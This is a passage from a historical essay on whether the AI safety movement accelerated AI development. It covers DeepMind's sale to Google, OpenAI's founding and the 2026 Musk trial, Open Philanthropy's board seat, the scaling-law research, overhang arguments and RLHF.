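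Hodson thinks Hassabis had plenty of cash and did not need to sell DeepMind. The LessWrong *Book review*, following Mallaby, describes growing financial trouble and a founder who disliked having to raise more money. The second account fits better with Thiel's withdrawal. It also explains why Google won, since Hassabis wanted computing power and Google could credibly promise it.

DeepMind made an ethics board a condition of its sale to Google, and Suleyman pushed hardest for it. Five years later, Hodson reported that the promise was backed by a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drawn up before the sale. According to one of his sources, the agreement gave the board control of any AGI DeepMind might build and prevented Google from taking the technology unilaterally.

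Evidence that the board did anything is much harder to find. Neither company named the board's members, though another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. Mallaby describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, where Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, and Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. DeepMind spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting one. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Because the agreement concerned AGI, the board may never have had occasion to use its main power.

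DeepMind's health division is a partial test of how well such promises are kept. Suleyman had set up an outside panel to review the division's work with British hospitals, and he wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts. In November 2018 Google took over the division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned. Hodson's sources say he left because he feared the panel was window-dressing, though its chairman defended it.

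### DeepMind without the movement

Hassabis would very probably have tried to start an AI company anyway. He had been preparing since the 1990s, and none of that preparation depended on Yudkowsky. But he would have lacked Thiel's money, and in 2010 few investors would consider a company that said it was aiming at AGI. He might have raised a smaller sum by presenting DeepMind as a games studio, since he had founded a games company before and his business plan for DeepMind involved designing games to pay for research.

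Willing investors were scarce only briefly, which limits how much time the movement could have saved Hassabis. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, none of whom came from the movement, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Google had started its Brain project the year before, and in 2013 it bought the small company the three had formed. Thiel complained around the same time that DeepMind had become too mainstream. If Hassabis had an even chance of finding other money at once, and would otherwise have had to wait two years for the boom, the Summit brought his company forward by about a year on average.

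However, a two-year delay might also have made it harder for him to hire. Hodson suggests that DeepMind's greatest accomplishment may have been hiring the best researchers early. A company founded in 2012 or 2013 would have had to outbid Google and Facebook for them. So without the movement, there might have been no DeepMind at all, and the same people might have done similar work in universities and large companies, with less of it aimed openly at AGI.

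The case that DeepMind accelerated AI is reasonable for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward, but weak for language models, which started the present boom. DeepMind led in reinforcement learning. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a decade earlier than experts had expected. Facebook was also working on Go at the time, but its program played only like a strong amateur, so DeepMind probably brought that result forward by several years. But DeepMind underestimated the value of making language models larger, and fell behind around 2019 before changing course.

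There is even less evidence of a change in which company led AI development. Google was already hiring the strongest deep learning researchers when it bought DeepMind, and the purchase extended its lead.

Race intensification has the best support, although Hassabis hoped to avoid a race by gathering the best researchers into one careful project. Instead, three of the richest buyers in technology competed for his company, and fear of what Google might do with it became one of the motives for founding OpenAI. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. The *Book review* on LessWrong questions this and says Musk and Sam Altman started the race. Even if the review is right, the movement is only indirectly responsible, because it helped DeepMind get its first money but did not choose the buyer or decide how Musk would react to losing.

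## OpenAI: a lab founded to counter a feared monopoly

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and a small group of researchers announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They believed that nobody could prevent advanced AI, and they did not want it to be controlled by Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. We know much more about how OpenAI began than about how DeepMind did, because Musk later sued his co-founders and the trial put hundreds of pages of private emails, texts and meeting notes into evidence (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026).

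### From *Superintelligence* to the first email

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in mid-2014. That August Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also read the book. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both men voiced these worries before they had an AI lab to promote.

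In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had also helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought AI researchers together with people who feared AI. Landau-Taylor considers the conference the immediate inspiration for OpenAI. He writes that Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, signed an open letter on AI safety there, months before they co-founded OpenAI. Musk also gave the institute $10 million. But thousands of people eventually signed the letter and very few founded a lab, so Musk's and Sutskever's signatures are weak evidence that the conference inspired OpenAI.

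Musk's interest in AI also predates the book, since he had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* (2026), Musk testified at the trial that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark. He was not a neutral witness, but his emails from the time show that he feared Google.

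### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top 50 or so researchers, pay them like start-up employees, and have a non-profit hold the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

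James Conant had said almost the same thing about the atomic bomb, but his rival was Nazi Germany, while OpenAI's was Google, a company whose researchers regularly published their results.

Altman's plan also implied faster AI development. A rival could beat Google to AGI only by building it sooner than Google would have, unless the rival also slowed Google down, for example by hiring away its researchers. Altman's email does not discuss this. In June he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He wanted five people to govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was under way, and Musk answered, "Agree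 on all."

In a November email that OpenAI has since published, Altman planned a rule requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk was more concerned with scale. He thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he wanted to announce $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not, and in the end he gave $38 million.

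On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. The single careful project that Hassabis hoped for alarmed Musk. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

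The founders also worried about extinction. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk in January 2018 that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. But monopoly comes up far more often in the emails, and the founders had a ready remedy for it in building a competitor, while nobody had a comparable remedy for extinction.

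### The quarrel over control and the 2026 trial

By mid-2017 the founders had decided that a non-profit could not raise enough money for the computing power they needed. In negotiations over a for-profit company, Musk wanted more than half the shares and control at the start. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and so thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same letter they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Outsiders are unlikely to settle whether Altman was a believer or an opportunist if his closest colleagues could not tell.

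Musk stopped the talks that day. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he proposed attaching it to Tesla. He left the board in February. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took large investments from Microsoft, and published less and less of its work. Musk, who founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023, complained that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft" (Fortune, 2023).

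Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the two sides gave incompatible accounts of why he had been involved. Musk testified that he had wanted an open-source non-profit as a "counterpoint" to Google. William Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company and left when he could not have total control of it. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) reports that Savitt also said Musk used to turn up every few weeks and "occasionally yelled at people for not moving fast enough". The 2017 emails largely support Savitt's account of Musk's desire for control, but they don't show that his fear of Google was a pretence, since he could have had both motives.

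On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* points out that the jury therefore did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the original mission. Musk said he would appeal.

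Two months later Musk conceded much of the charge this case raises. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports him as saying that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had ended up speeding the race. MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* (2026) quotes him as saying that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one could be sad about it "or join the club". That reasoning weakens his concession, because if every road leads to acceleration, nobody did much harm by taking one, including Musk, who now runs xAI.

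### Objections at the launch

OpenAI's founders first proposed to prevent a monopoly by giving AI away. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI, so that no small group could dominate the rest.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex had many rationalist readers, replied within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015). He granted that if AI improves gradually, the main worry is who controls it, and OpenAI's approach makes sense. But Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so suddenly that nobody has time to react. Alexander imagined a program that is as clever as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has solved a great mathematical problem and begun building a ring around the sun. A balance of power between many similar AIs would not have time to form.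 If a safe AI is also harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing the research helps whoever skips the safety work.

An acquaintance whose name is redacted in the court papers sent the essay to Musk on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within an hour with a fair summary of the argument, which he did not dispute. He wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

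Within three weeks of the launch, the founders had privately accepted that openness, the policy most people associated with OpenAI, was temporary. They did not hide this completely, since in March Brockman drafted an answer for Wired saying that giving away all research might not be the best approach in the long run. But people who joined or praised OpenAI because it would be open had good reason to feel misled later.

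Others defended openness. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects, and he expected the first human-level AI to need a great deal of computing power. If he was right, published code is much less useful to a careless amateur than Alexander feared, though it still helps a careless company or government. In *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) noted that the AI safety community itself disagreed about openness, because many people had good reason to fear a concentration of power. Since the movement was divided over the policy OpenAI was named for, it had no single view of OpenAI either. In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark counted the lab's creation as good news, while Yudkowsky came to see it as a disaster.

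Ben Hoffman, a rationalist blogger, made an objection that did not depend on a hard takeoff. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that however dangerous DeepMind might have been alone, a credible competitor close behind could only make it more dangerous, because each lab would have a new reason to hurry. He added that by sharing its results, OpenAI was making it easier for further competitors to appear, some of which might not care about safety at all.

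The fight over salaries supports his first point. Brockman saw rivalry even in cooperation, believing that Hassabis had created the Partnership on AI, an industry body, "to steal OpenAI's thunder". There is also evidence for the second point, although the beneficiary was an old competitor. In July 2017 Sutskever proudly reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated figures to run an obstacle course. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, warned Musk that a lab which could not compete with Google but kept publishing might be "making things worse" by helping Google for free.

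The standard reply to Hoffman is that a race was coming anyway, so it was better to have a safety-minded lab in it. Its proponents also mention the safety researchers OpenAI hired, but those researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind, which had its own safety team. The reply therefore depends mainly on whether the race was inevitable.

### The grant from Open Philanthropy

Fifteen months after the launch, the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (2017), announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other director were to oversee the lab's safety and governance work, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife give. The same announcement acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art, so the funder knew it was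 paying for capabilities research.

Open Philanthropy argued that the partnership would be worth more than the research the money paid for, because a director could influence how OpenAI approached safety while the organisation was still young. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties helped Karnofsky understand the lab unusually well but made it harder for him to judge it impartially.

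Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He thought that OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges, did not need the money and had given the board seat in exchange for an endorsement. The most important safety funder now supported OpenAI, which gave people in the movement who had doubts about working there one less reason to stay away.

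Hoffman was probably right about the endorsement but underrated the money. The $1 billion was a pledge, and the $30 million grant was not far below the $38 million that Musk actually gave. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000, and estimated the cost at no more than about $18 million over the following year. One year's instalment of the grant would have covered over half of that. The grant became even more valuable when Musk withdrew, because its donor had committed to three years. But OpenAI already existed and had other ways to raise tens of millions. Compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2023, the grant looks tiny as a contribution to anything OpenAI built in those years.

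The seat gave Karnofsky a vote and a chance to raise concerns, and he seems to have used it mostly to get the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. In September 2017 Altman told a colleague that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and might offer much more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had not committed to anything. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was a director.

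In early 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karnofsky about the grant. Karnofsky accepted that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else being equal. But he called it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had been a negative force, and guessed that it took the dangers more seriously than whichever company would otherwise have done similar work. He was defending his own decision, and he gave this answer ten months before OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman.

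### The removal of Altman in November 2023

Karnofsky had left the board in 2021 because his wife and her brother had founded Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked for him at Open Philanthropy, took his seat. On 17 November 2023 she, Sutskever and two other directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

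Landau-Taylor describes this as a failed attempt by AI "doomers" to get rid of Altman and suggests that Toner may have instigated it. But the directors' stated complaint was about Altman's honesty, and Sutskever, whose vote they needed, was one of OpenAI's founders. Testimony from the trial suggests that honesty and safety were hard to separate. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She did not believe him, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*.

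The board seat that Open Philanthropy obtained in 2017 therefore carried power, since there were only six directors and the four who removed Altman needed Toner's vote. But the board had authority over the non-profit, while the staff and Microsoft could take everything valuable elsewhere. During the 2017 negotiations, Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because they expected the company to matter more than any individual once it was close to AGI. Six years later, the staff threatened to leave, which reversed the removal of Altman that Sutskever had voted for. Toner lost her seat in the settlement, and Open Philanthropy lost most of the influence that had been the whole justification for its grant.

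### Whether a similar company would have appeared

William Kiely argues on LessWrong that the movement helped create OpenAI but that its help was not necessary. Musk came to see AI as enormously important in large part because of Bostrom and the safety community, and prominent members such as Tegmark welcomed the lab. But Kiely thinks that in a market economy, several firms would eventually have competed to build powerful AI anyway. Their founders would have told themselves they were doing it for good reasons, and billionaires like Musk would have responded to some other pitch. He adds that the timing might have been different.

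That last qualification matters a great deal, because the charge of acceleration is that the timeline would have been different. Kiely argues persuasively that DeepMind would have had competitors anyway. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI research by 2015. But the argument gives little indication of when another independent company with enough money and talent to frighten Google would have aimed at AGI.

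OpenAI's founding may have had little effect on the pace of AI development in its first two years. Its founding researchers would have been doing AI research in any case. John Schulman had an offer from DeepMind, Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and Google tried hard to keep Sutskever. All three companies had more computing power than OpenAI. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, against OpenAI's 600. Moving some of the world's best researchers to a place with so few chips could even have slowed AI down a little. But the founding immediately gave DeepMind a rival whose declared purpose was to build AGI first.

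The journalist Karen Hao argues in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI's course was not inevitable, and the emails support this. In 2017 and 2018 the founders considered merging with the chip company Cerebras, selling a cryptocurrency, relying on donations, joining Tesla, and eventually becoming a government project. If Musk had got his way, many of the same researchers might have spent the following years on self-driving cars. Kiely and Hao can both be right, because DeepMind was likely to face some competitor, even if not this particular one. The movement's responsibility for faster progress, as opposed to fiercer competition, therefore depends less on OpenAI's founding than on its decision after Musk left to put its money into ever larger language models.

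## Safety researchers and the scaling of language models

OpenAI's safety researchers led much of the work to scale up its language models. Dario Amodei, who ran the safety team, helped the company move from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, February 2019) to GPT-3 (175 billion, May 2020). Between those releases, his group published evidence that larger models would perform better.

### The scaling law

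A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. Scaling a model means keeping roughly the same design but adding text, computing power and parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers already knew that scaling tended to help. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Amodei and seven co-authors measured how much it helped.

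Their yardstick was the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. For a model with N parameters, as long as neither text nor training time holds it back, the loss L follows

L(N) ∝ N^(−0.076).

Signal IA Rouge's *Scaling Laws*, a short summary of the paper, also gives an exponent of −0.095 for the amount of text. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84. This 16% cut would lower a loss of 3.0 to 2.52, raising the probability that a model typically gives the right word from about 5% to about 8%. GPT-3 has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, which should cut the loss by about 30%. Halving the loss with parameters alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

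The returns diminish steeply but predictably. As the blogger ht0324 explains in *Scaling Laws Paper*, the results form a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. A lab can therefore train a few cheap models, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times more expensive before paying for it. To an investor, this makes a large training run look less like a research gamble and more like building a factory. The law does not predict which skills a lower loss will bring or whether customers will want them, and nothing guarantees that the line will continue. Willison (2024) quotes Amodei calling scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on but was not certain of.

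An earlier OpenAI paper had implied that a lab with more computing power should use most of it to add parameters. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found instead that parameters and training text should grow in about equal proportion, with roughly 20 words or word pieces per parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size that was trained with about the same computing power. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) lists valid concerns about the result, including wide confidence intervals and disagreement between its three methods, but credits it with laying a foundation for later scaling.

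There is little sign that the 2020 paper influenced investors by itself. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI six months earlier. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Bill Gates was the last holdout, and a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through. Hao also reports that the leaders of Google and Meta would not fund comparable scaling until after ChatGPT. The paper's first audience was researchers. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI and wrote *What just happened?*, thinks it did a lot to alert academics to the possibility of AGI.

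### Who wanted larger models

The first GPT, in 2018, was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, and it was not a safety project. Radford was exploring what a network could learn from predicting text, and Sutskever had long believed that networks would keep improving as they got larger.

Amodei came to language models through his work on human feedback. In 2017 his team had used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips, and he wanted to try the method on something closer to human values. He told Hao in 2019 that he needed a model "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values". GPT-1 was too weak for that. While Radford gathered more text, Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models, ending with GPT-2.

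Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, supported this. He told Sebastian Mallaby that the team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions and then thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger." Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* also names Paul Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling that became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". That seems to be a mistake, as Christiano told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes he opposed the strategy inside OpenAI. But Christiano stayed, and Ngo could find no public criticism of the strategy from his time there, so outsiders could easily take his presence as an endorsement.

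OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse, and gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Fortune (2025) reports that many academics thought the danger was overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and then, months later, the whole model. The warning brought GPT-2 far more attention than GPT-1 had received.

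Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 graphics chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. Hao writes that until then a run on a few dozen chips had counted as large, and that some colleagues argued for smaller steps. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that it would have time to make the model safe. Ngo believes Amodei also wanted a bigger lead over China. Sutskever, Altman and Greg Brockman backed him for their own reasons, so OpenAI would probably have built something like GPT-3 without him, though perhaps later and smaller.

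Other companies were also training larger models. Nvidia reached 8.3 billion parameters in 2019, Google reached 11 billion that October, and Microsoft reached 17 billion in February 2020, a tenfold increase on GPT-2 in a year. Another year at the same pace would have produced a model of GPT-3's size in early 2021, less than a year after the real one. But without the safety team's work on both GPT-2 and GPT-3, a delay of one to two years seems more likely, because some of the other companies' work was a response to GPT-2 and each tenfold increase costs far more than the last. Hao goes further and argues that only OpenAI could have set off the race to build such models. Ngo rejects this because falling computing costs would have made large models affordable to other companies anyway.

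### A retraction about the scaling laws paper

Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, despite how likely it was to accelerate AI. Commenters on LessWrong objected, citing evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months. One had heard from "a well-placed source" that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's roles as team leader and the paper's senior author. He still found it odd that a paper could come out over its team leader's objections, and suspected that the source was being too kind, but he withdrew the claim.

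The evidence for the delay is stronger than the evidence for Amodei's opposition, which is hearsay. Neither would establish his motives, because a researcher worried about a race would have withheld the results, but so would a company that wanted a head start, and by most accounts Amodei wanted OpenAI to have one. The retraction also doesn't change the effects of the paper, which came out in January 2020 and included the exponents for any lab to use.

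### Larger models for safety research

The case for scaling as safety work is partly right. Researchers can't learn how a model responds to instructions, or whether it answers honestly, if it can barely hold a conversation. Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how people can supervise capable AI, defended Christiano's practical work in the comments under *What just happened?*. He argued that researchers need to try simple methods on real systems first to tell whether a more elaborate method adds anything.

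But this shows only that safety researchers need capable models at some point, not that they should hurry to build them. Another commenter pointed out that once models are good enough to reveal a problem, researchers have the same amount of time to work on it whether that happens early or late. If it happens early, they lose years they could have spent on problems that do not need such models. Someone replied that companies may fix a visible problem even if the world does not agree to stop until they do, so early practice could still be worth something.

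Under Amodei's plan, the leading lab could avoid rushing by stopping and using its lead for safety, but this part of the plan failed. OpenAI published a description of GPT-3 in May 2020 and began offering outside developers access in June. Hao reports that the launch drew researchers at Google, Meta and several Chinese companies towards large models, even where their bosses were not yet interested. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done very little of the safety team's engineering differently. This fairly describes the results, though people with different aims can still need the same tool.

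### DeepMind turns to language

DeepMind had paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Demis Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the world it described. When Ngo worked there, the only language work he knew of was training characters in game-like worlds to follow instructions. Legg's "danger team" was building a large virtual world called Gaia, where agents could hunt and eat one another. The team hoped the agents would become intelligent as animals had.

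Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Mallaby writes that his arrival "tipped the balance". Irving knew that OpenAI already had models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and though he could not say so, he told his new colleagues that they had to do better. He also rewrote a paper from his time at OpenAI for them. "Language Is Enough" answered Hassabis directly by arguing that people's writing records what they have learned from experience of the world, so a model can pick up much of that knowledge from text. In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which had 280 billion parameters.

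This is an unusually clear case of a safety researcher carrying an idea from one frontier lab to another. It is harder to say how much time this saved DeepMind, because GPT-3 appeared only months after Irving arrived, and Hao thinks GPT-3 convinced the lab to put more resources into language. DeepMind would surely have noticed GPT-3 without him, so he may have brought Gopher forward by some months. Those months also mattered outside DeepMind, because Gopher was the model that Chinchilla beat, and the Chinchilla paper showed other labs how to get more from the same computing power.

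Ngo recalls colleagues arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning, DeepMind's usual method. Marks still thinks they are. Language models mostly write out their reasoning in words that people can read, which helps anyone trying to supervise them. But if language was the missing ingredient, as it now seems to have been, then moving DeepMind to language models also put it on the faster route to AGI. Ngo doubts that the argument was sincere, because the labs that made it went on to apply reinforcement learning to their language models.

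### The overhang argument

Some people in the movement went further and argued that faster progress now could itself reduce the danger. An overhang is unused potential, such as spare chips or investment, that could later produce a sudden jump in capability. Christiano's version, in passages that Ngo quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. At any time there are cheap ways to make AI more capable that nobody has bothered to use.
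2. If cautious people leave them alone, they pile up like "dry tinder".
3. When the rewards become obvious, other people will invest heavily and use them all in quick succession.
4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than gradual progress, because it leaves less time to study systems that are almost powerful enough to do great harm.
5. Investing more in language models now will therefore slow progress later, when it matters most.

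Christiano applied this to spending on training as well. He thought it would be significantly better if the first AI that transforms the world cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a world already spending heavily has less room for a sudden increase. He wrote this in 2023, three years after GPT-3 came out, so it doesn't show why OpenAI built GPT-3.

Sam Altman's version was about chips. Ngo remembers him making it in person in 2022 or 2023:

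1. The world's stock of chips keeps growing, whatever AI researchers do.
2. If AGI arrives later, it will have more chips to run on, so it can work faster or in more copies.
3. Finding the right algorithms sooner, while chips are scarcer, therefore makes the transition slower and safer.

If the stock doubled every year, for example, a delay of three years would give the first AGI eight times as much hardware.

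In both versions of the argument, dangerous AI arrives sooner, but researchers get more time with nearly dangerous systems. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much more useful the later time is. If early scaling brings the most dangerous period forward by two years but stretches it from six months to nine, the world loses 24 months of preparation and gains three months with nearly dangerous systems. That is worthwhile only if one late month is worth more than eight early ones. Someone who thinks safety research depends on access to advanced models might accept that, but someone who thinks it needs a long series of theoretical steps, each building on the last, would not.

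### Which rebuttals succeed

Ngo complains that people picked whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up and assumed that some other input would hold progress back, which he calls a "bottleneck of the gaps". One person excuses work on algorithms because chips are the limit, while another excuses raising money because ideas are the limit, and together they remove both limits. His criticism is right about the movement as a whole, because each excuse works only if everyone else leaves the other inputs alone, and they did not. It does not refute a person who can name an input that nobody can speed up.

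Ngo also offers a simpler objection, that starting earlier lets people get further by any given date. This doesn't refute the overhang argument because, as a commenter replied, its defenders already agree. Their claim is about how fast AI improves after reaching a given level, and that progress could still be slower if AI reaches that level while chips are scarce.

Altman's later conduct makes it hard to treat the overhang as one of his real reasons for moving fast. Ngo was shocked to learn that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, since someone who fears a surplus of chips should not be trying to create one. OpenAI has since become the centre of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* forecasts will exceed 9 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. Christiano's argument does not depend on Altman's sincerity, so Altman's change of plan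 does not undermine it.

The most damaging objection to the overhang argument in this exchange is a factual one about the supply of chips. Altman's first step assumes that this supply grows on its own, but impressive models attract money, and much of that money buys chips. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. If scaling early also brings the chips early, an AGI that arrives sooner may have just as much hardware available. The commenter who defended the overhang argument conceded that this effect could undermine it, though he had not worked through the details.

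Ngo's last rebuttal concerns the "software-only singularity", a scenario in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that their capabilities grow explosively without new chips. Ngo does not expect it, but several prominent safety researchers, including Christiano, take it seriously. Ngo argues that they cannot also count on a hardware shortage to keep progress slow. Marks found this persuasive and called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

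The charge of contradiction goes too far. AI systems doing research with fewer chips would still run fewer experiments. OpenAI's own figures illustrate this dependence on chips. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, by mid-August 2026 the company's research agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, and the heaviest users among its researchers were each using more than $7,000 of computing a day. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help.

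A weaker form of the objection holds up better. One commenter granted that fewer chips would mean a slower intelligence explosion, but thought AI was likely to start improving itself just as spending on hardware was growing fastest. In that case, he argued, the people who hurried to use up the overhang brought the dangerous period forward into the worst possible years, though he acknowledged that this was uncertain. Defenders of the overhang argument can always answer that the surge would have been worse later, which is why Ngo calls the argument unfalsifiable.

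## Human feedback training and ChatGPT

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often failed to do what people asked. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, and it replied with three more story assignments. One writing exercise often follows another on the web pages it had learned from. InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further with RLHF, wrote a story about the frog.

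OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which launched on 30 November 2022 and set off a rush of investment. No other alignment research is so directly linked to a commercial success.

### How the method works

OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write good answers to requests, many of which came from its customers. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers to about 13,000 requests. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, already makes a model much more useful.

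Next, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. From rankings for about 33,000 requests, OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. The method assumes that a person's chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

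Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices of the contractors who had trained them. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choices nearly as well as another contractor would have.

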